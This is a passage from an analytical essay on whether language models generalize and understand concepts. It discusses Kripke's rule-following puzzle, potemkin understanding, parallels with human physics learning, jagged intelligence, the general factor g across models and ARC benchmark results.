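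### Sums longer than those in training

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models. A model's training examples correspond to Jones's past sums. Testing the model on new examples adds only finitely many more cases, so passing does not show that the model has the general rule either.

Six existing models received further training on addition, using numbers of up to 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits depending on the model, and were then tested on longer numbers. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, 13.6% when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and 2.3% when they were three or four digits longer.

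After extra training on the structure of numbers, a probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal numbers with 85% accuracy, up from 13%. But the model still got only 0.1% of the longest sums right. Marking which digits belong in the same column worked better, raising another model's score on the longest sums from 0% to 34%, although the marks did not show how to carry.

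Barman and colleagues also gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right.

These results are good evidence that the models' ability to add does not extend far beyond their training, but Kripke's problem is different. A model that nearly always fails on slightly longer numbers isn't even disposed to give their sum. Kripke's puzzle would remain for a model that never made a mistake, and it applies equally to people. Barman and colleagues also accept that longer numbers test whether a model can represent them at all, not only whether it can add them.

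Wrong answers alone do not show that a model has learned an incorrect rule, because the answers may not follow any rule. To show that the model has learned one, researchers would have to state the rule and use it to predict the wrong answers.

### What inspection and retraining can add

Wu's running sum does make predictions of this kind. If White removed a stone and opened one more liberty beside the starting stone, the sum for the line would rise by 1. The sum for the ring after 40 steps would rise by 5, from 21 to 26, because it counts the starting stone's liberties five times, once at the start and twice from each direction. Researchers could look inside a network for a number that settles on lines but keeps growing from layer to layer on rings.

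Wittgenstein remarked that if knowing something is a state of some apparatus in the mind, there should be two ways to identify it, by its effects and by how the apparatus is built. The teacher in his example has only the effects, the numbers the pupil writes. Researchers who study a network can use both, as Nanda and colleagues did when they worked out a network's method of modular addition from its weights.

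Researchers can also copy a network before they correct it and try a different lesson on each copy, which the teacher cannot do with the pupil. They could train one copy on rings of a single size and another on rings of many sizes, then test both on the same unfamiliar rings. If the original network already computed the set of liberties but something interfered, a few examples of one kind might correct its errors on most rings. If it had no way to record which stones it had counted, it would more likely learn one kind of ring at a time, as KataGo seems to have done. This evidence is indirect because retraining may replace the old method instead of revealing it.

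Kripke considered whether how a machine works could settle what someone means by "plus". He objected that real machines are finite and break down, and that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine is supposed to do. Similarly, inspecting a network could show that it computes the running sum, but not that it should have computed the set. Inspection would still be useful, because someone who knew the network's method could predict which groups it would misjudge, and by how much, whatever they called the concept.

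## Defining a concept correctly and misapplying it

A language model, unlike a Go network, can be asked to define a concept, and it may define the concept correctly but then misapply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but when it had to write in one, it used words that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they didn't.

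A teacher who heard only the explanation would probably have assumed that the speaker could also use the rhyme scheme. Why is that assumption usually safe for people, and is it safe for language models?

### Why a short exam can be enough

No exam can cover every case, but a teacher can learn a lot from a few subtraction problems because children tend to get them wrong in a limited number of ways. Some always take the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. Others change a zero to a nine when they borrow from it but forget to take one from the next column.

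| Method | 68 − 25 | 52 − 17 | 305 − 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 43 | 35 | 138 |
| Always takes the smaller digit from the larger | 43 | 45 | 262 |
| Turns a zero into a nine without borrowing further | 43 | 35 | 238 |

The first question does not distinguish these methods, and the second exposes only one of the mistakes. Each method gives a different answer to the third, so if children used no other methods, that question alone would show whether a child could subtract.

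Mancoridis and colleagues put the idea formally. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as "305 − 167 = 138". An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that, for every f in F_h,

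if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In the table, "305 − 167 = 138" is a keystone set by itself, because only the correct method gives 138. Suppose some children subtract correctly unless the top number has two zeros in a row. They also get 138, so the teacher has to add a question like 4003 − 1267. Whether a set of questions is a keystone set therefore depends on who might take the exam.

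A language model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if its interpretation agrees with f* on a whole keystone set but differs elsewhere. Each text where the two differ is a potemkin, named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Someone who meant quus by "plus" would likewise pass any exam of small sums.

Human exams are valid for language models when the set of interpretations models can have, F_l, equals the set people can have, F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim that the exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do, which is too strong. A model that answered 0 to every subtraction would have a misunderstanding that no child has, but the exam would still expose it. An exam is invalid only if some model has a wrong interpretation that gives the right answer to every question.

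### The test on 32 concepts

The experiment used definitions as keystones, on the assumption that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They got 94.2% of the 224 definitions right.

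The models then had to use the concepts in several ways. In classification, they judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, they produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and containing the word "gravity". In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is based on the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly.

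| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row needs care. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification to make a rate of 1 mean chance:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

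The models therefore classified about 72% of the examples correctly. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models made the fewest mistakes on classification, even though it has the highest rate.

Results also varied greatly by subject. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generation was 0.16 for psychological biases, 0.40 for literary techniques and 0.71 for game theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory item. The extra conditions in the tasks probably explain part of this variation. One task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs, sometimes with no number repeated, that had exactly a stated number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which neither player can do better without the other doing worse). A person who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake while arranging 18 numbers,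 which would be a failure of performance rather than competence. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing answers, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

For psychological biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. In one post, a man worries about how closely his girlfriend guards her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he was showing "naive cynicism", a tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives. A model could understand naive cynicism and still disagree with the psychologists about whether this man showed it.

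Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that defining a concept is too weak a test of understanding, since a teacher might also want to see a student use the concept a few times. They added a requirement that models classify several examples correctly, then tested them on ten more such questions. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better. In response to the objection that people might fail the tasks too, the researchers gave examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. They selected the examples for that purpose, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

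### When a model rejects its own examples

A model might misapply its definition because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule. If its rule were that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, it would write poems that way and then classify them as haikus. A model without a consistent concept of a haiku might write a poem as an example and later classify the same poem as not a haiku.

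To tell these cases apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether what it had written was an instance of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of the 2,880 cases. The published incoherence score is 0.22 because it, too, is double the raw rate. Overall scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

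*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* concludes that the models hold conflicting notions of the same idea. Some may, but a model can also contradict itself because it is better at judging examples than at producing them. People can often hear that two words don't rhyme without being able to think of a word that does. GPT-4o's rhymes fit this explanation, since it gave a correct definition and apparently judged its own lines correctly. Incoherence also makes the paper's formal definition hard to apply, because it assigns each model a single interpretation f. If a model counts the same poem as a haiku on one occasion and not on another, it is unclear which interpretation to compare with f*.

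A second automatic test started from ordinary exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It then graded those answers, along with versions into which it had deliberately put a subtle error. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

In one case, a model correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but later rejected this answer. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model may also fail to detect its mistakes. But it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every contradiction comes from misunderstanding,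 and a person could get the cousin question wrong just by losing count of the generations.

The two automatic tests also rank the models differently. o3-mini was the most coherent model on the first test, but its rate on the second was 0.66, slightly worse than average.

### Can people define things they don't understand?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on any of these tasks. Economics students wrote examples for game theory and psychologists labelled answers, but nobody checked how many people who can define a slant rhyme can also recognise one. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection and points out that students often memorise definitions without understanding them. It also objects that doubling makes the error rates look worse, and halves the rates for all three tasks. Only the classification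 rate had been doubled, so the post's rates for generation and editing are half what they should be. The post's guess is still that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did.

Physics teachers have found a large gap between stating a principle and using it. In 1998 the physicist David Hestenes reported that nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law at the start of an introductory course. By the end, fewer than 15% fully understood it, judging by a test of basic concepts. Under this law, two colliding objects push on each other equally hard, but a student who can recite it may still say that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car does on the truck.

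Students can also solve standard problems without understanding the physics behind them. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), Eric Mazur described two questions about electric circuits from an exam at Harvard. One asked students to calculate a current and a voltage. The other needed no calculation and asked, among other things, whether light bulbs would get brighter or dimmer when someone closed a switch. The average mark was 6.9 out of 10 for the calculation and 4.9 for the light bulbs. About 39% of the students did substantially worse on the light bulbs than on the calculation, and only 9% did the reverse.

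More practice does not necessarily close the gap. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied 27 Korean students who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. Many still had common difficulties with basic mechanics, and there was little correlation between the number of problems they had solved and how well they understood it. Halloun and Hestenes found in 1985 that a conventional university course raised scores on a test of basic mechanics by only about 10 to 15 percentage points.

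These studies undermine the assumption that a correct definition, or a good mark on a standard exam, shows understanding in people. They don't refute the formal framework, because a set of questions that a student can pass without understanding the concept is by definition not a keystone set. But researchers therefore have to test people to find out which questions are keystones, and the experiment skipped that step. The third law may also be harder to apply than most of the 32 concepts. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, only has to count syllables to use the definition.

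Research on subtraction gives the premise more support. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many children who seem careless are following a faulty procedure exactly, like the ones in the table of subtractions. Brown and Van Lehn describe programs that analysed thousands of students' work and helped produce a large catalogue of these "bugs". They suggest that children who reach a step they can't do, such as borrowing from a zero, improvise a way round it, and that different improvisations produce different bugs. A teacher who knows the catalogue can choose questions that expose most of the bugs.

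But some children switch between several bugs during a single test. Mistakes in other subjects may be even less orderly. Webb, Herman and Cabello designed a language test in which each wrong answer would point to a particular misconception about pronouns, but the pupils' answers to matching questions, and the reasons they gave, were too inconsistent to diagnose specific errors. Halloun and Hestenes likewise found that nearly every student mixed ideas from different theories of motion and applied the same idea inconsistently.

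VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that children mostly learn arithmetic by generalising from worked examples rather than by understanding the teacher's explanation. If so, a child can subtract perfectly without knowing why borrowing works, and a teacher may learn little about the child's understanding from correct answers. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes the opposite problem in language models, which explain principles they can't reliably apply, and contrasts this with Dennett's view that competence usually comes before comprehension. But physics students who recite Newton's third law and misapply it have this problem too.

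So the premise seems only partly true. Human misunderstandings are orderly enough for a carefully designed exam to be useful, but not for a definition to guarantee understanding. Human and model mistakes may still differ in kind. A student who says that the truck pushes harder probably believes that bigger things push harder, and a teacher can use that belief to predict the student's other mistakes. It is harder to think of a belief that would lead GPT-4o to define a rhyme scheme correctly, break it and then notice.

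A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) did this in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, with 400 people and seven models that are now old. One item stated that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. As a group, the models did no better than chance, while most people's answers were correct. The best model, GPT-4, got 83% right. Dentella and colleagues add that GPT-4 did worse than the best people, the 51 who made no mistakes. The other 349 people also did worse than those 51, which shows why a test of models needs human scores and not just an assumption about what people can do.

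### Results from newer models

The potemkin rates are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced the models tested. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a method similar to the incoherence test, though they did not rerun the original benchmark. Each model responded to a request and then judged whether its output met that request. The scale is the reverse of the incoherence test's, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

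| Model | Agreement on its own valid examples | Agreement on its own invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Average of all ten | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The two averages in the last row correspond to an incoherence of 0.22 on the earlier scale, the same as in 2025. Models may still have improved, since the two tests used different concepts and instructions. GPT-4o, which did worst on the earlier test, came close to perfect agreement on several of the new concepts. This suggests the scores depend heavily on which concepts researchers choose and how they word the task. The samples were also small, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

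The models did far worse when they had to give a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation and then say whether the explanation was incomplete. Their average was −0.08, about what guessing would produce.

A model that agrees with itself can still be wrong, however. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models tended to repeat more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after allowing for scores on a medical exam. One possible reason is that a model that approves of almost anything will often agree with itself and also let mistakes through. They say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

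Newer models can have trouble with definitions themselves. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. All five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were better at spotting false definitions than at accepting correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of the models looked for faults and sometimes invented them, though Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient.

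Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. But other kinds of machine learning have hyperparameters too, so a model could reasonably have called this definition too narrow.

*The Counterexample Game* (2026) had models define concepts, find counterexamples to the definitions and then repair them. The repairs did not steadily improve the definitions. In successive definitions of an expert, for instance, the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times. People also find it hard to define an expert, so this is weak evidence that the models lack the concept.

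Some evidence suggests that the gap between knowing and applying is closing. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a case study in Minecraft, concludes that the gap in applying knowledge is shrinking rapidly for the most advanced models, and that working out what they need to know is becoming the bigger problem. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) measures such a gap as a model's accuracy in identifying what someone believes, feels or intends, minus its accuracy in using that to predict or evaluate what people do. It also reports both accuracies, because a difference near zero could mean that the model is good at both tasks or bad at both.

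*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked models to work out the laws of invented worlds from observations. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) rather than our world's mass times acceleration (F = ma). Models passed 6 of 15 trials, and they failed for different reasons. GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time, but in three of its five trials it wrote them as a redundant and disorganised list. Gemini fell back on F = ma in four of its five. Its mistake resembles the one many physics students make when they believe that an object in our own world needs a steady push to keep moving at a steady speed. With only five trials per model, the scores are rough.

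## What uneven abilities show about intelligence

Most of the failures described so far, such as those with rings of stones in Go or rhyme schemes in verse, were within a single subject. Language models work in almost every subject, so researchers can also compare one model's performance on very different tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post on 25 July 2024 to describe how models can solve complex mathematical problems but say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the wording to "jagged technological frontier", which Ethan Mollick and his colleagues had used in 2023. Mollick pointed this out within minutes of the post, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase.

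*How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) gives a more recent contrast. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car behind.

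A version that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) reports that one company gave 53 models the question ten times each, and only five reliably recommended driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the errors to "salience bias", in which models focus on the stated distance and overlook the unstated need to bring the car. One model wrote that the question was trickier than it sounds but still recommended walking.

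Contrasts like this may not show that the models lack general intelligence, because psychologists and AI researchers use "general" in different ways and the human evidence is complicated.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between human mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. Psychologists summarise the pattern with a general factor, g, which usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

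The simplest statistic of this kind is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, its share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If ten tests all correlate with one another at r = 0.5, a general factor computed as their first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance in standardized scores. A large general factor therefore shows that the tests correlate, but not why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) accordingly separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that supposedly causes it.

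In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind has N small, independent skills that matter equally, and every test draws on a random fraction p of them. Each test then uses pN skills, and two tests share about p²N, so their correlation is roughly

p²N / pN = p.

If every test draws on half the skills, the tests correlate at 0.5, close to the figure for human test-takers, even though no single skill is general.

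The correlations also allow for exceptions. Kim Peek, who helped inspire the film *Rain Man*, could recall the contents of thousands of books but had trouble doing up his buttons. In the 1980s Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin studied savants who did poorly on general intelligence tests but could name the weekday of a given date. The savants used regularities in the calendar and did not just recall memorised dates. Weakness in other areas is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a person's outstanding ability as mere memory.

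How easy a task feels to people can also mislead them about how hard it is for a machine. Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, yet could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people notice the effort only when they reason. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sums this up in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), saying that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

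The car-wash question doesn't require sight or movement, but it may be hard for a related reason. People seldom write down that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, because everyone knows it.

### Do language models have one?

Ilić and Gignac treated language models like people taking a battery of tests. They collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests in March 2024 and found that all the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 tests. Krakauer found a figure of 90%, using only 19 models and five tests.

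Other researchers needed more than one factor to explain models' scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained most of the variation: comprehension, reasoning and basic language modelling. The research group Epoch AI found one dominant component in a later set of scores, plus a second that it called "Claudiness". Models high on this second component, typically Anthropic's Claude models, were good at long tasks that used software tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

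So tests of models correlate at least as strongly as tests of people. This could be because later models tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce correlations in a collection that mixes old and new models. Krakauer checked this by comparing each model's score with the score predicted from its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which suggests that release date explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

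In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's general score also correlated at 0.54 with its number of weights. A larger model trained on more text could improve at thousands of separate skills at once. By Thomson's arithmetic, this would produce a general factor even if the model had no general method of solving problems. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor they found reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have learned.

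Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, which left little variation in scores to correlate.

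He reports too that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24. That sounds like evidence of trade-offs. But his five tests have almost equal weight in the general factor, and when a model's overall level is subtracted, any test on which it does better than that level has to be offset by others on which it does worse. If what remains varies about equally on each test, the average correlation must be

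−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25,

whatever the models are like. Only the pattern of the remaining correlations is informative. Competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science, and school word problems go with programming.

### Correlated but uneven

Models can have such a strong general factor and still be jagged, because the factor reflects how models compare with each other, while jaggedness is about how each model's scores differ across tests. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on olympiad problems and 10%, 20% and 30% on everyday questions. The correlation between the tests is a perfect 1, and a general factor explains all the variation between models, yet every model scores 60 points lower on the everyday questions. A constant difference between two tests doesn't affect their correlation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average score ranged from 18% on one test to 74% on another,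 though some of that gap must reflect how hard the tests were.

Human correlations don't show that each person is even, either. Suppose two tests correlate at r, and each person's score on each test is expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The standard deviation of the difference between a person's two scores is

√(2 × (1 − r)).

When two abilities correlate at 0.5, the difference between a person's standardized scores on them has a standard deviation of 1, so someone with an average vocabulary could easily do better than five people in six at mental arithmetic. For the models' correlation of 0.73, the standard deviation is about 0.73. Measured against one another, models are therefore somewhat more even than people. This is partly because the sample ranged from tiny models to large ones, and testing toddlers alongside adults would raise the human correlations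 too.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but that this fails for AI. Across models, a high score on one broad test does predict a high score on another. The predictions that fail are the ones people make about models from their experience of other people. Anyone who can do olympiad mathematics can work out how to get a car washed, so observers assume the same of a model.

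In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how far a model's profile of abilities differs from a person's. They defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They drew ten areas, including mathematics, memory and vision, from a leading theory of human abilities and made each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not keep learning from experience as a person does. A system equally good in all ten areas could also score 57%, so the total is of little use without the scores for each area.

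The ten areas are also based on how abilities vary among people, and abilities may vary differently among models. Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate factors for reasoning, reading, specialist knowledge and mathematics, as in people, but the statistical model built on that expectation gave impossible results. They instead found a single smaller factor beneath the general one, which combined reading and knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues' profile is a reasonable guide to which human abilities a system can match, but its categories may not correspond to anything inside the system.

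How hard people expect a question to be is also an imperfect guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues gave several families of models five kinds of task, including addition and anagrams, and graded each item by how hard people would expect it to be. The models made more mistakes on harder items, but even the strongest models made mistakes on easy ones, and newer versions improved mainly on the hard ones. On nearly every task, no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to rely on the answers. Newer models were also less likely to decline a question, so more of their failures were confident wrong answers. These models are old now, but the car-wash question suggests that later models show the same pattern.

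### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks all such scores measure the wrong thing. As Krakauer summarises the argument of Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), developers can buy skill with enough training data, so skill does not imply a general capacity to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

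generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure averages this over a range of tasks. Priors are what the system has built in from the start, experience is what it has met in training, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience. If one player masters a game after ten rounds and another after ten million, their final skill may be equal, but the first has shown far more intelligence.

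On this view, a system that learns skills separately, and only with a great deal of training, should have uneven abilities. Bhatia's 15-puzzle model is a small example, since it trained on a million worked solutions without learning to start from a nearly finished board. Chollet told the newspaper that AI has "a lot of different skills" but not general intelligence. The correlations don't refute him, because a system that learned many skills separately could still produce them.

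The definition is hard to apply. A child comes to a puzzle with priors from evolution and years of handling objects, while a language model comes with trillions of words, and nobody has a common unit for the two. Chollet tried to get round this by designing his ARC puzzles to rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Experience is also hard to assess. Some five years before her Quanta interview, Mitchell remarked that machines did not seem able to transfer their brilliance to a new domain. In the interview, she finds the idea of transfer hard to apply to models "trained on everything", because outsiders can't tell which tasks are new to those models.

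Chollet's measure also concerns intelligence, not understanding. A pupil who needed two hundred examples to learn long division may understand it as well as one who needed five. Inefficient learning is a reason to suspect that a model has memorised, which researchers can check by testing the model on new cases.

### Mitchell's argument about world models

Mitchell's essay draws a different conclusion from the gaps. A world model, in this debate, is an internal representation of how things are and how they affect one another. She cites a study from Apple that added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and the size of five kiwis makes no difference, but all the models did substantially worse on the altered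 problems. The argument seems to be:

1. A system that represented the situation as people do would not go wrong because of a detail that plainly doesn't matter.
2. Language models do go wrong in this way.
3. Therefore, whatever world models they have are not like ours.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that language models have no world models. Mitchell is careful to leave open whether they do, writing of "world models", if any. She went a little further in a March 2026 interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. She said that dealing with novelty requires a collection of world models, and that she did not think language models had that capacity yet. She also agreed that people are not very general either, and suggested that their generality comes more from their social surroundings than from individual intelligence.

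The first premise is doubtful. People are also misled by irrelevant details, as strong chess players were by the familiar checkmate, and some pupils would surely subtract the five small kiwis. A system could also represent the situation correctly but still answer using a shortcut. Evidence about how the relevant fact affects the decision would help.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, provide some for the car wash. They took seven models whose output probabilities are open to inspection and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they computed

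s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive if the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the place is near. If a model used the fact that the car must be there as a person does, distance would hardly matter for the car wash, and s would stay negative throughout.

In all seven models, the car-wash curve instead had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. The difference between the two errands affected the models' answers, but only as one more consideration added to the distance. In six of the models, the car-wash curve favoured walking at 100 metres and crossed over to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

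The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right only because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away (s = 0.9), so a shift of about −2.5 was enough to make it choose "drive" at every distance. Its curve still fell as the distance grew. These measurements describe the models' choices, not the mechanisms behind them, but they support Mitchell's cautious conclusion better than the wrong answers alone do. The models do take the car into account, though not in the way a person picturing the trip would.

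### The human yardstick

Some researchers reply that machine abilities look jagged mostly because we compare them with our own. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept" in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. People are uneven as well, and would look strange by a calculator's standards, since they can recognise a thousand faces but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. This objection resembles the one about anthropocentric bias in judging single failures, but it applies to the whole profile of abilities.

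Morris and colleagues therefore build the comparison with people into their measure. For each task i they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z values across tasks, after extreme values are capped, for example at 3 and −3. A model that is equally far above people at every task therefore has an index of 0.

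The paper illustrates this with two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on the first set of ARC puzzles, which gives an unevenness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. The newer model's scores were more even mainly because it did better on the puzzles.

The indices also depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. In the example, the mathematics score is relative to human experts. Most ordinary adults would solve almost none of the competition problems, so if the score were relative to them, both models would probably reach the cap of 3. The indices would then be about 2.0 and 1.3.

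So a statement that a model is jagged should specify which people it is being compared with. But the reply about the yardstick doesn't cover every case. The kiwi problem needs the same sum with or without the remark about size, so if a model can solve only one version, we can call its performance uneven without comparing it with people. Failing because of an irrelevant detail is a weakness by the standards of the task itself, whereas failing at something people happen to find easy may show only that a mind is different.

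### When a gap closes

Some gaps have closed very quickly, which suggests that they did not reflect a permanent limit of these systems. ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles, came out in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0%, according to the table OpenAI published with the model.

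ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with game-like puzzles that have no instructions. Untrained people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the best model at launch at 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

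These results are evidence against the view that the earlier scores proved what language models could never do. It is less clear what the models gained. Developers could not train on the hidden test puzzles, but once the format was public they could generate any number of similar ones, and the test's prominence gives them a reason to. On Chollet's definition, a score that depended on that much practice would show skill but not much intelligence.

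Early results on ARC-AGI-3 give this suspicion some support. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, could already solve well over half of ARC-AGI-2, and very little of that ability seems to have carried over. But the new puzzles also require exploring and planning over many moves, and the scoring rewards using fewer moves, so a score near zero overstates the failure. Models then went from near zero to most of the marks in only six months, which could mean either that they had become better at learning or that developers had become better at aiming their training.

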